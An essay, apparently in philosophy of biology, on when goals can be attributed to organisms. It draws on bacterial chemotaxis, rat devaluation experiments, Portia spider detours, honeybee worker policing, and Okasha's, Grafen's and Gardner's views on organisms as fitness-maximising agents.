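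The cells in this experiment were swimming towards a modified aspartate that they do not metabolise. The American biochemist Julius Adler had found similar results in 1969. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, he showed that bacteria are attracted to some chemicals that are useless to them, and are not attracted to some that they consume in large amounts. He also had mutants that could no longer swim towards a certain chemical but could still metabolise it.

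"It seeks food" is still a decent guide to a bacterium's behaviour for someone who knows nothing about receptors. Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, report that among chemically similar substances, the strongest attractants tend to be those that bacteria prefer to consume. Bacteria that evolved the ability to break down pollutants have apparently also evolved to swim towards them. But "it tumbles less while the attractant's concentration is rising" is about as short, and it also covers attractants that are not food.

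A slightly fuller version of this rule also predicts how fast the cell drifts. Because *E. coli* responds to proportional changes in concentration, it drifts at a steady rate where the concentration rises by the same percentage with every step, and slows down where the concentration rises by the same amount. We could not have predicted this difference by attributing a desire for food to the cell.

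Attraction and nourishment are connected because ancestors that swam towards these substances ate better. This is an ultimate rather than a proximate explanation. In some species the benefit is less direct. Colin and colleagues suggest that the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* follows ethanol because it leads to decaying plants, rather than for its food value.

Adler's conclusion may not hold for all bacteria. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a modelling paper, cites growing evidence that in some species metabolism itself affects swimming, apparently through changes in the chain of reactions that supplies the cell with energy. There is some evidence of this in *E. coli* too. A cell that worked entirely this way would respond to whether a substance was nourishing it, so "seeks food" would describe it much better than it describes the cells Adler studied.

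### The marble and the thermostat

In the 1970s the American philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) explains the two main properties Nagel had in mind. Plasticity means that a system can reach the goal from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means that the system keeps heading for the goal despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. Nagel's example was the human body keeping its blood about 90% water. *E. coli* has both properties. Cells reach the sugar from any side, by a different zigzag path each time, and a cell that tumbles and heads away from the sugar soon tumbles again.

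A marble in a bowl also seems to meet the first two requirements. It ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and it rolls back if someone pushes it away. Nagel added a third requirement, orthogonality, to exclude the marble. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure, but roughly, the thing that compensates must be able to vary independently of the thing it compensates for. The marble fails because its position fixes the force that pulls it back, so nobody can change one and keep the other. *E. coli* passes, because in a strain without CheR and CheB that Krembel and colleagues used, the attractant could change while the tags stayed the same.

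Okasha thinks definitions of this kind have failed anyway, mainly because too many goals fit the same behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, give the example of animals reliably ending up dead, from many starting points and despite many disturbances, though it would be odd to call death their goal. The goal also cannot simply be the place where the behaviour ends, since a salmon may swim for its home stream after the stream has dried up.

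Experiments can sometimes narrow the choice. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that rise and sink every day. Tests with artificial lights can show that they are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks the behaviour evolved for something that goes along with brightness, probably safety from predators. Someone who only watched the plankton in a lake could not tell these two goals apart.

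Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, proposed a stricter condition. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, complains that Dennett often wrote as if people were free to take the intentional stance towards anything, thermostats included. Under Bennett's "unity condition", talk of wants and thoughts is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

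Bennett illustrated the test with an imaginary sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Other animals get food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. The situations may have nothing in common except that the animal can do something in them to get food, and the movements may be alike only in that they usually succeed. Bennett allowed for mistakes by including situations in which it looks to the animal as if it could get food. A description that left out the goal would then miss what unites these cases. A thermostat fails the test because it always does the same thing for the same reason.

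*E. coli* also fails Bennett's condition. The cell responds to many substances through several kinds of receptor, but the receptors all act on CheA, and the result is always a change in how often the cell tumbles. One could object that nobody knew of this shared mechanism until biochemists studied the inside of the cell. Sugars and amino acids are not much alike chemically, and a biologist in 1960 might well have thought that the attractants had nothing in common except being good for the bacterium. It would be strange if *E. coli* had a goal only until someone discovered CheA. Bennett can answer that his condition is about what the episodes have in common, whether or not anyone has found it yet. But then a biologist who applies the condition to an animal is always partly guessing about the mechanism.

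### Rats that stop pressing

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. It may press because it wants the pellets and expects the lever to produce them. Or the rewards may have built a habit of pressing whenever the lever is there, without any expectation of what follows. As long as the rat likes the pellets, the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson described a way to separate them. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to put some rats off the food they had worked for and others off the other food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had been put off the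 food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

The design rules out three other explanations. All the rats had been ill and had come to dislike one of the foods, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Disappointment with the pellets during the test cannot explain it either, because no pellets were given. Pressing had not made the rats ill, so a mere habit of pressing should have survived. The rats seem to have combined two things they learned at different times: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now nasty.

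Practice can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets were paired with illness, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists now commonly use this difference to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a 2021 review, describes goal-directed actions as those an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits as more automatic behaviour that may happen to reach the same goal.

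*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports a clear case of habit in 20 rats. Each of two signals told the rats which of two levers to press for pellets. Lithium then made one group averse to the pellets, and these rats ate far fewer of them than the others did. But in a test without food, they pressed about as much as the other group and, like that group, mostly chose the correct lever. They pressed less than the others only when pressing produced pellets again (p < 0.001). Their learned dislike of the pellets did not affect their pressing until pellets arrived.

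Anyone watching such rats before the illness would have seen hungry animals working for sugar, and could have predicted their behaviour well from the intentional stance, though for some of the rats the prediction would have been right for the wrong reason. This is awkward for an instrumentalist who judges a goal only by how well it predicts the behaviour at hand. It is less awkward for Dennett, who can say that the two kinds of rat show different patterns, because further testing does reveal a difference in their behaviour.

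Fodor could reply that nothing around the rats distinguished the two groups in the test without food, so whatever made one group press less was inside them. That is surely right, but it does not follow that the difference took the form of a sentence in the rat's head, as Fodor believed. The experiment shows that the value a rat currently places on the food helps cause its pressing, but not how the brain stores that value. Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine later found that rats learn a food's new value largely by eating it, so a rat's "desire" for pellets is probably not much like a person's considered opinion of them.

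Dickinson drew two criteria for goal-directed action from the experiments. The goal criterion requires the action to depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. Inducing illness tests this criterion. The instrumental criterion requires the action to depend on the causal connection between the action and its outcome. If the experimenter changes which action produces the food, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson thought that rats meet both criteria.

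Okasha and several others think the second criterion is too strict. An animal might remember where water is, want some, and go there, without being able to learn in general what its actions cause. That would be enough to say that it acts on something like a belief and a desire. Okasha instead proposes calling behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible. He admits that this criterion is vaguer. It also makes whether behaviour counts as goal-directed depend on how good people are at thinking of other explanations.

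The instrumental criterion excludes some behaviour that looks more intelligent than it is. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where the food dish moved away twice as fast as they approached it, and came towards them if they walked away. The chicks kept running after the food. They apparently could not learn that their own movements controlled the dish, so their approach may have been a fixed response to the sight of food, even though a chick running to its dish in an ordinary pen seems clearly to be pursuing a goal. Without the criterion, we would lose the distinction between such a response and the pursuit of a goal.

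Neuroscientists have also looked for goals in the brain more directly. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained mice to visit a series of reward locations in a repeating order and then changed the locations many times. The mice learned the structure of the task well enough to use it on the first trial of a new series. Most of the neurons recorded in the medial frontal cortex, near the front of the brain, responded to the mouse's progress towards its next reward. One neuron might fire near the start of each trip between rewards and another near the end, and their activity stretched or shrank to fit the length of the trip. Some also fired at a fixed point in the task after a particular step of the series.

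Information about how far the mouse has progressed towards a goal doesn't identify the goal. But together, the neurons tied to particular steps carried information about the whole series of steps to come, which is much closer to a representation of something the animal has yet to reach than anything in *E. coli*. Recordings like these show only correlations. To show that the activity makes the mouse go to one place rather than another, researchers would have to change it and see where the mouse goes.

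These neurons also raise a problem for Bennett, who found it incredible that physiology would reveal anything common to all of an animal's food-seeking but absent from its other behaviour. If physiologists did find such a state, they would meet Fodor's demand but remove Bennett's reason for appealing to the goal. The best reply is probably that researchers could recognise these neurons only by describing the mouse's behaviour in terms of goals, because the stretches of its route differ in length and direction and have little else in common.

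### A spider's detour

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. When a *Portia* sees prey it cannot reach directly, it looks around for some time and then takes a detour, often losing sight of the prey on the way. It seems to have planned the route.

Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, uses the spider *Portia* as an example of misplaced talk about beliefs and desires. On this account, the spider decides which way to move at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. The rule happens to take it to the prey, and no planning is involved. Dennett would have accepted such a finding as evidence against planning. Bennett quotes him as saying that a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account".

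The experiments behind this account support a more limited claim. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata* (1999), Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew gave spiders a view of a lure and two routes. In some tests, one route had a gap. The spiders first looked at both routes, then mostly at the complete one, and usually headed for the route they had looked at most.

Two rules seemed to explain this. While a spider was looking along a horizontal feature that led away from the lure, it kept turning in the same direction. When the feature ended, as it did at a gap, the spider turned back towards the lure.

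So the spider need not imagine walking each route and compare the results. But the rules apply to how it looks around before it leaves, and something still has to preserve its choice of route once the lure is out of sight. The rules also refer to the lure, since the spider turns away from it and back to it. They explain more simply how the spider finds a route to the prey, but they still treat it as being after the prey.

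Later work makes it harder to deny that the spiders plan. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species from *Portia*'s subfamily. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one containing prey. Water surrounded the tower's base, so the spider had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and choose between two walkways. Sometimes it had to pass the wrong walkway before reaching the correct one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. A rule based only on the lines in view at each moment would not explain this.

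Cross and Jackson had also tested what *Portia africana* remembers about its prey. They let a spider look at a dead spider mounted as a lure for 30 seconds, then hid the lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, fewer spiders leapt at the lure if it was now a different kind of prey. Turning the same prey to face another way made no significant difference. The spider seems to keep some record of what it was about to attack. This is weaker evidence than the rat experiments provide, since it doesn't show that the spider chooses a route because of what the route leads to.

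### Using the stance to design experiments

Barrett warned against stopping at the impressive explanation, whereas Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, recommended the intentional stance to students of animal behaviour as a way to think of experiments. His main example was the vervet monkey. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler had played recordings of vervet alarm calls to wild vervets in Kenya. The leopard call tended to make the monkeys run into trees, the eagle call made them look up and the snake call made them look down.

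Dennett listed increasingly ambitious explanations of why a monkey gives the leopard call. It may call simply because it is frightened, which requires no goal. It may want the others to climb a tree. Or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard. These explanations make different predictions. For example, a monkey that calls only out of fright should also call when it is alone. Dennett reported that a male travelling between groups silently climbs a tree when it meets a leopard, which suggests that having an audience affects whether a monkey calls.

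Bennett thought that Dennett left too much of this to luck, and showed how to choose between the last two explanations. The test is to find situations in which calling would make the other monkeys aware of a leopard but would not make them climb a tree, perhaps because another response would suit them better. If the monkey still calls, the goal that explains all of its calls is to make the others aware of a leopard. Bennett thought this was as close as anyone could get to showing that an animal without language wants others to believe something.

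Cheney and Seyfarth later tried a related test on macaques. Mothers that had seen food or danger did not call more when their young could not have known about it than when the young had seen it too. This counts against the most ambitious explanations, at least in macaques. Okasha finds Dennett's hopes for the method "somewhat optimistic", but here the method led to an experiment with a clear result, and the experimenters did not first have to settle whether monkeys really have beliefs. An instrumentalist can count this as a success, though a realist can point out that the experimenters were trying to find out which explanation was true.

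### Cells, tissues and the charge of projection

Okasha draws a more general conclusion from the failure of Nagel's definition. The philosophers in that debate agreed on a long list of goal-directed processes, including the growth of a tadpole into a frog, the control of body temperature, a salmon's journey home and the writing of an article. These processes have different mechanisms, and understanding one does not help in understanding the others. Apart from psychologists and neuroscientists, biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed". Okasha suggests that the processes may have nothing in common except that they all look to people like the work of someone with an aim. In that case the term does not name a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone classifies things that way.

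There is good evidence that people react like this very easily. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that most viewers of a short film of two triangles and a circle describe the shapes as chasing or helping one another. DiFrisco and Gawne use the film as evidence of a bias towards seeing purposes. The science writer Philip Ball objects in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move that way, so viewers are right to see a purpose and merely attribute it to the shapes instead of the filmmakers. As DiFrisco and Gawne accept, a bias does not show that any particular attribution is wrong.

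Okasha's argument is convincing about the list as a whole. It is much weaker against the narrower claim about rats, and he himself says there is no reason to attribute every animal goal to projection. He also suggests that a realist could keep the general term by reserving it for processes in which an inner state represents the end and helps bring it about. The rat would then probably qualify, and *E. coli* would not.

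In their essay *Cognition All the Way Down* (2020), the biologist Michael Levin and Dennett wanted to extend talk of goals. They wrote that engineers have had a practical science of machines with goals since the 1940s, and that biologists should catch up and treat cells and tissues as agents. In the passage that Ball quotes, they say such agents need not be conscious or understand anything, and need only a structure that lets them use information to perform tasks, beginning with staying alive.

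Work from Levin's laboratory gives an idea of what they had in mind. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported that tadpoles with deformed faces partly corrected them over a few months. Misplaced jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal positions, along paths they don't take in ordinary development. This is an impressive example of persistence in Nagel's sense. The result leaves open whether anything in the tissue represents a normal face, or whether each part just responds to its neighbours.

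Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find it surprising that Dennett put his name to the essay, since he usually justified talk of goals by its usefulness and the essay sometimes reads as if cells really have them. They propose a rough test for which things are candidates for having goals, which is whether the thing could keep itself going and reproduce if moved to a random place in its normal surroundings. A bacterium could, but a heart could not, because surgeons would have to connect it in exactly the right way. They set aside whether a bacterium represents anything.

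They still think it can be useful to talk about the purposes of things that fail their test. "The heart is for pumping blood" is very short, while a full account of how the heart works would fill a book. Such phrases can also suggest what to investigate next. The danger is that people mistake the shorthand for the mechanism and stop looking for the real one, or apply the shorthand under conditions where it no longer holds.

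DiFrisco and Gawne go further in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, where they reject the claim by biologists such as Sonia Sultan that agency is an empirical property. They argue that a researcher can remove a protein or stiffen a tissue and see whether a wound still heals, but cannot take away the organism's agency and leave its parts alone. The goal of healing also doesn't help predict when healing will go wrong and produce a tumour. In their view, the only things to explain are adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the mental goals of animals with complex nervous systems, of which there may be very few.

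Ball replies that natural selection explains why foxes chase hares but explains almost nothing about a particular chase, which depends on how hungry the fox is, how risky the chase looks and much else. He thinks agency is a real property that arises from such mechanisms, as melting arises from the behaviour of molecules. But melting has a temperature that anyone can measure, and agency so far has nothing comparable. Ball is right that an ultimate explanation can't replace a proximate one. However, physiologists and students of animal behaviour already study hunger and risk, and he does not show that a general theory of agency would help them do it better.

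DiFrisco and Gawne's most useful point is that a goal explains something only if researchers can detect it by some means other than the outcome it is supposed to explain. They doubt that this is possible without appealing to natural selection. Adams and Dickinson did it with rats by changing the food's value while the rats were away from the lever, then testing whether this affected how much they pressed it. The test relied on neither the rats' evolutionary history nor verbal reports. It is hard to think of an equivalent test for wound healing, because an experimenter would have to make healing worth less to the tissue without altering the mechanisms that heal it, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

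### The four questions

| | *E. coli* | Rat | *Portia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Small, once the rule for tumbling is known | Large early in training | Large |
| Rivals | The tumbling rule is as short and more accurate | Habit explains pressing after long practice, but not before | Scanning rules explain the choice of route, but not the memory of prey |
| Determinacy | The attractant, rather than food | The particular food that pressing earns | Prey of a particular kind |
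| Inner basis | A record of past concentration | A current value for the food, which affects pressing | A memory of prey, known only from behaviour |

Dennett can accept all three goals as patterns of very different worth, and it would not matter much to him if the bacterium's turned out to be worth nothing. Bennett would reject the bacterium's goal and accept the rat's, and would want to see how many different ways the spider *Portia* has of reaching its prey. For Fodor, a goal requires an inner state with the right content. The rat comes closest to having one, but only while it still presses the lever for the sake of the food. After enough practice, it may no longer have that goal in Fodor's sense, although its hunger and its pressing look much the same.

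The rat's goal is not completely determinate either. The experiments show that it wants one food rather than another, but not whether it wants the taste, the texture or the relief from hunger, and perhaps a rat's brain does not separate these. The experiments also give no sign that the rat represents its own survival or its descendants, and biologists who describe an animal as pursuing fitness do not mean that it represents these things.

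## The honeybee worker as a pursuer of fitness

Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. A biologist may well explain this by saying that the workers want the queen's sons reared instead, and Okasha uses this explanation as an example of how evolutionary biologists talk. Neither Okasha nor these biologists think that bees have this wish. Unlike "the rat wants pellets", which is a proximate explanation, the statement about bees is an ultimate explanation in psychological language. It concerns the advantage that made egg-eating spread among the bees' ancestors.

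### Brothers and nephews

Female honeybees develop from fertilised eggs and have two copies of each gene, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one. Workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries and can lay eggs that would grow into males. The males in a hive may therefore be a worker's sons, her brothers (the queen's sons) or her nephews (the sons of other workers).

A worker's relatedness to a son or brother is the probability that he has inherited a copy of a gene picked at random from her. For a son this is 0.5. For a brother it is 0.25, because the gene has a one in two chance of having come from her mother, who then had a one in two chance of giving the same copy to him. The genes she got from her father don't add to her relatedness to her brothers, because they have no father.

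Her relatedness to a nephew depends on how many males the queen mated with. Two workers share a gene through their mother with probability 0.25. A father has only one copy of each gene and gives it to all his daughters, so workers with the same father share everything that came from him. If the queen mated with *n* males and used their sperm equally, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*n*, which adds 0.5/*n*. A worker passes on half her genes to her son, so her sister's relatedness to him is

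0.5 × (0.25 + 0.5/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's average relatedness to her nephews is 0.375, and she is more closely related to them than to her brothers. With two mates it is 0.25, and she is equally related to both. With more than two, she is more closely related to her brothers. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker's average relatedness to her nephews is 0.15 or a little less. If a worker eats a nephew's egg and the colony rears a brother in his place, a gene that made her do so gains about a tenth of a copy on average.

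A worker is still more closely related to her own sons than to any other male in the hive. On relatedness alone, she does best if she lays eggs and eats everyone else's, so "wants the queen's sons reared" describes her second choice. A few workers do lay eggs, and Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to estimate that they lay about 7% of the male eggs in colonies with a queen. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

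### Testing the explanation

According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Starr suggested in 1984 that workers should stop one another from reproducing when they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Ratnieks turned the suggestion into a genetic model in 1988. A year later, Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybee workers treat male eggs laid by workers differently from those laid by the queen. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) report that in the 24 trials, across 20 colonies, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) remained after 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%). Queen-laid eggs were therefore about 67 times as likely to survive.

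Biologists call this behaviour worker policing, but they could have attributed other goals to the bees. One group of researchers suggested that workers were removing eggs that would never hatch. But workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, and colonies that have lost their queen rear large numbers of workers' sons, so most worker-laid eggs must be viable.

The possibility that policing makes the colony more productive has been much harder to rule out. Workers that lay eggs and fight over laying are not gathering food, and they may lay more male eggs than the colony can rear. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, allowing for the tendency of related species to be alike. They found no significant link between workers' relatedness to the two kinds of male and the share of males that were workers' sons (p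 = 0.13). Workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to queens' sons in 43 of the species, yet they produced less than a tenth of the males in 30 of those species. European hornet workers police one another even though their queens usually mate once.

A larger comparison did find the link. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report in their review that, across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. This hundredfold difference is good evidence that relatedness matters. But 14% is still very low for species in which relatedness alone gives workers no reason to interfere. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion using a genetic model, in which small effects of policing on the colony's efficiency can make the prediction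 from relatedness fail.

So "wants the queen's sons reared" and "wants a productive colony" both fit the honeybee worker, and comparisons with other species suggest that each is partly right. A biologist can be more confident about inclusive fitness, a broader goal that covers both. It counts a worker's own reproduction plus her effect on her relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

Attributing this broader goal also yields numbers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers should lay if nobody ate their eggs, by comparing what a worker gains from laying with what she gains from working. They consider a large colony in which workers produce most of the males. If a son counts as 1, a sister and a nephew each count as *r*, the relatedness among workers. Suppose that *e* workers lay and *w* workers work. By switching to laying, a worker gains about (1 − *r*)/*e*, since some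 of the males reared will be her sons instead of average males. She loses about 2*r*/*w*, since the colony has one worker fewer to rear young queens and males. Gain and loss are equal when the proportion of workers that lay is

(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

For species whose queens mate once, *r* is 0.75 and the prediction is 14%. For honeybees, *r* is about 0.3 and the prediction is 54%. Colonies that have lost their queen provide a natural test, because workers there stop policing. In such honeybee colonies, 36% of workers had active ovaries at the peak, a month after the queen's removal, compared with 0.07% in colonies with a queen. The prediction is one and a half times the observed figure, but observing colonies with a queen would not have led anyone to expect a figure close to it.

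Wenseleers and Ratnieks also compared ten species. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers had active ovaries in the species where workers were more closely related, as the formula implies. In colonies with a queen, more workers had active ovaries where relatedness was higher, contrary to what one would expect if workers were simply devoted to their kin. This is because policing tends to be less effective where relatedness is high.

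### What the workers respond to

A worker can do all of this without knowing who anyone's mother is. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, researchers kept ant workers without a queen and gave some groups queen-laid eggs, some worker-laid eggs and some no eggs. At the start, all groups destroyed nearly every worker-laid egg within a day. After nine weeks, 77% of worker-laid eggs survived in the groups that had been given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% in those given queen-laid eggs and 18% in those given none. Getting used to eggs does not alter relatedness, so the ants were apparently following a rule like "eat unfamiliar eggs", which in an ordinary nest mostly removes the eggs of other workers.

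Other insects can exploit such a rule. Parasitic workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs in the colonies of another African subspecies, and the host workers do not remove them, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. A host worker that wanted the queen's sons reared, and recognised that the eggs were a parasite's, would have good reason to eat the eggs.

Okasha argues on more general grounds in his 2022 paper that the bee has no real wish. He says its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid, and that it is "simply obeying its hormonal impulses". In an interview for Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, he was more cautious. When one of the hosts brought up Lars Chittka's experiments on bees that solve puzzles, Okasha agreed that whether some invertebrates really represent goals is an empirical question. He was right to concede this. A bee might represent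 a goal when it works out how to reach food and still eat eggs by a fixed rule, just as people plan some actions and perform others by reflex. The evidence so far suggests that workers follow a rule about eggs when they eat them. Nobody has found a state in the worker that represents the queen's sons, let alone inclusive fitness.

### What a goal adds to a list of functions

If the bee's "goal" is only the function of its behaviour, biologists could drop the word and talk about functions. Okasha discusses this in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), a book about what he calls agential thinking, the practice of describing an evolved thing, or evolution itself, as an agent that chooses means to a goal. As Robert Wilson's review of the book explains, the things in question are usually organisms, and the goals are interests that they pursue through strategies. (Treating natural selection itself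 as the agent is a separate practice, which needs a separate defence.)

Okasha answers by distinguishing a trait, which has a function, from the whole organism, which has a goal. A meerkat's alarm call may have the function of alerting other meerkats, but it is the meerkat that notices a predator and tries to alert them. He compares this with psychology, where part of the brain processes an image of a car, while the person sees the car and steps aside. Inferring a goal of the whole organism from the functions of its parts requires assuming that the parts work together.

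For people, Okasha takes this unity to require that their goals be at least roughly consistent with one another and that their actions tend to further those goals. If someone fell far short of both requirements, we could no longer say what they were trying to do. Okasha thinks that talk of an organism's goals presupposes a biological counterpart, a unity of purpose in which the overall goal is the organism's fitness or inclusive fitness.

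The assumption that a worker bee's traits all serve one goal is substantial. A biologist could list the functions of fifty traits without ruling out a fifty-first that evolved to work against the rest. If the biologist adds one short line saying that all the traits serve the worker's inclusive fitness, readers also learn what to expect of traits that nobody has studied yet, such as policing in 1984. Okasha concludes that treating the organism as an agent captures "a real pattern in nature" that talk of functions alone does not capture.

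The pattern has exceptions, which counts in its favour, because it means a biologist who assumes unity of purpose can be wrong. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* is a parasite that has to get from an ant into a sheep. Every evening, an infected ant climbs to the tip of a blade of grass and clamps itself there with its jaws, which makes a sheep more likely to swallow it. Most of what the ant does, such as foraging, still promotes its own survival and reproduction. As Okasha puts it, the ant seems to be pursuing two incompatible goals at once, and a biologist who treats it as a unified agent will not understand its behaviour.

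Each of the ant's behaviours still has a good functional explanation. Foraging feeds the ant and its nest, and climbing delivers the fluke to a sheep. Only the inference from these functions to what the ant wants fails. One can attribute the climb to the fluke instead, on the view that the fluke wants to reach a sheep and uses the ant to get there, but this means admitting that the boundary of a body does not always mark the boundary of an agent.

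Like parasites, genes that spread at the expense of the organism carrying them are a source of disunity. Okasha discusses such genes but thinks they are exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their own genes and cells. One is fair meiosis, which normally gives each of two alleles an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm. Since these mechanisms usually work, what helps one of an organism's genes spread mostly helps the others too, and biologists can usually call the organism an agent without being misled.

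### Grafen's theorems and a population that cannot reach its best type

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give this way of talking a mathematical foundation. Okasha quotes his description of an organism's phenotype (its observable traits) as an "instrument" that the organism uses "in pursuit of a maximand", meaning the quantity it is trying to maximise. Population geneticists seem to have no place for maximands. They follow the frequencies of alleles, for example with an equation due to George Price:

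Δ*p̄* = cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄*.

Here *p* is the share of an individual's copies of a gene that are the allele in question, so it can be 0, ½ or 1 in an organism with two copies. The individual's fitness is *w*, and bars mark population averages. If inheritance is fair, the equation means that an allele becomes more common when individuals with a higher *p* tend to leave more offspring.

Grafen's project, which he calls formal Darwinism, connects Price's equation with the mathematics economists use for a person choosing the best available option. Grafen proved that if every organism already has the phenotype that maximises its fitness, out of those available, then selection is changing no allele's frequency and no available mutant could spread. He also proved the converse. If some organisms do better than others, each allele's frequency changes according to the allele's covariance with their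 success, as in Price's equation.

These results don't prove that natural selection makes organisms maximise fitness, as a standard case from genetics shows. Suppose that a gene has two alleles, A and a, and that AA individuals have a fitness of 0.9, Aa individuals (heterozygotes) 1 and aa individuals 0.8. Heterozygotes are also the fittest in the case of the sickle-cell allele where malaria is common, because one copy protects against malaria and two cause a serious disease.

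If A makes up a proportion *p* of the copies and mating is random, an A allele finds itself paired with another A with probability *p* and with an a otherwise. Its average fitness is therefore 0.9*p* + (1 − *p*), while that of an a allele is *p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). Selection stops changing the frequencies when the two are equal:

1 − 0.1*p* = 0.8 + 0.2*p*, so *p* = 2/3.

At that point, newly conceived individuals divide as follows.

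| Type | Share of the population | Fitness | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4/9, or 44% | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Aa | 4/9, or 44% | 1 | 0.44 |
| aa | 1/9, or 11% | 0.8 | 0.09 |

Mean fitness is about 0.93, and more than half of the population does not have the fittest genotype, the heterozygote. Selection cannot raise mean fitness further with only these two alleles, because heterozygotes do not breed true. A population made up only of heterozygotes would have a mean fitness of 1, but half of their offspring would be AA or aa, and the mean would fall to 0.925 in one generation.

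The example is consistent with Grafen's theorems. A new allele that gave every carrier a fitness of 1 would spread, at first by about 7% per generation. Because such a mutant could succeed, the theorems do not imply that everyone is already at the optimum. Nor do they guarantee that the population will ever get there, since the mutation may never happen. They describe what it would mean for organisms to behave like successful maximisers, but biologists have to find out how nearly organisms do so.

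The example also shows that unity of purpose differs from optimality. It involves no conflict between an individual's traits of the kind the fluke creates between the ant's climbing and its foraging. An AA individual can have complete unity of purpose and still be worse off than its heterozygous neighbour, because unity concerns what an organism's traits evolved to do, and a trait may have evolved to do something without doing it as well as possible.

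### Gardner's objection

Andy Gardner, an evolutionary biologist who builds models of this kind, thinks Okasha makes the practice look stranger than it is. Okasha begins his book by asking why it should help to treat organisms as agents, when scientists do not usually get anywhere by treating things as though they had attributes they lack. Gardner replied that scientists do this all the time. Ecologists who study cycles in rabbit numbers may treat population size as a complex number, with an imaginary part. Even the real part is a fiction, since it allows for fractions of a rabbit. Physicists use point masses and perfectly straight lines. Gardner thinks a model should be judged by whether it produces new hypotheses and testable predictions, and that philosophers miss the point when they inspect its fictions without looking at how scientists use them.

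Heterozygote advantage can keep a trait from reaching its optimum, but this would not be a problem for Gardner's view. Saying that a trait has an optimum presupposes an agent and a goal, but it doesn't imply that the trait is at its optimum, and Gardner does not claim that it is. An agent can pursue a goal without reaching it, as a chess player does when he loses.

Gardner and Okasha also value different things in the "fundamental theorem" of the geneticist R. A. Fisher. According to this theorem, selection raises mean fitness at a rate set by the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation due to the average effects of single alleles. Okasha warned that this does not show that many generations of selection will produce perfect adaptation. The example with A and a supports his warning. Individuals differ in fitness, but both alleles do equally well on average, so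 the additive variance is zero and selection does not raise mean fitness. Gardner accepts that the theorem does not promise perfection. For him it matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and the organism's fitness as its goal, or its inclusive fitness when relatives affect one another.

Okasha answers that the justification for treating organisms as agents has to be empirical, and his account of unity of purpose illustrates this. An ecologist can use complex numbers to model rabbits, hares or lemmings without first finding out anything special about them, but whether it helps to treat an ant as an agent depends on whether a parasitic fluke has infected it. The fiction of agency works when something is true of the organism, and it is reasonable to ask what that is. Gardner can't easily disagree, since he insists that modellers must specify the right agent, and that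 choosing the individual or the group can make a substantive difference to their predictions.

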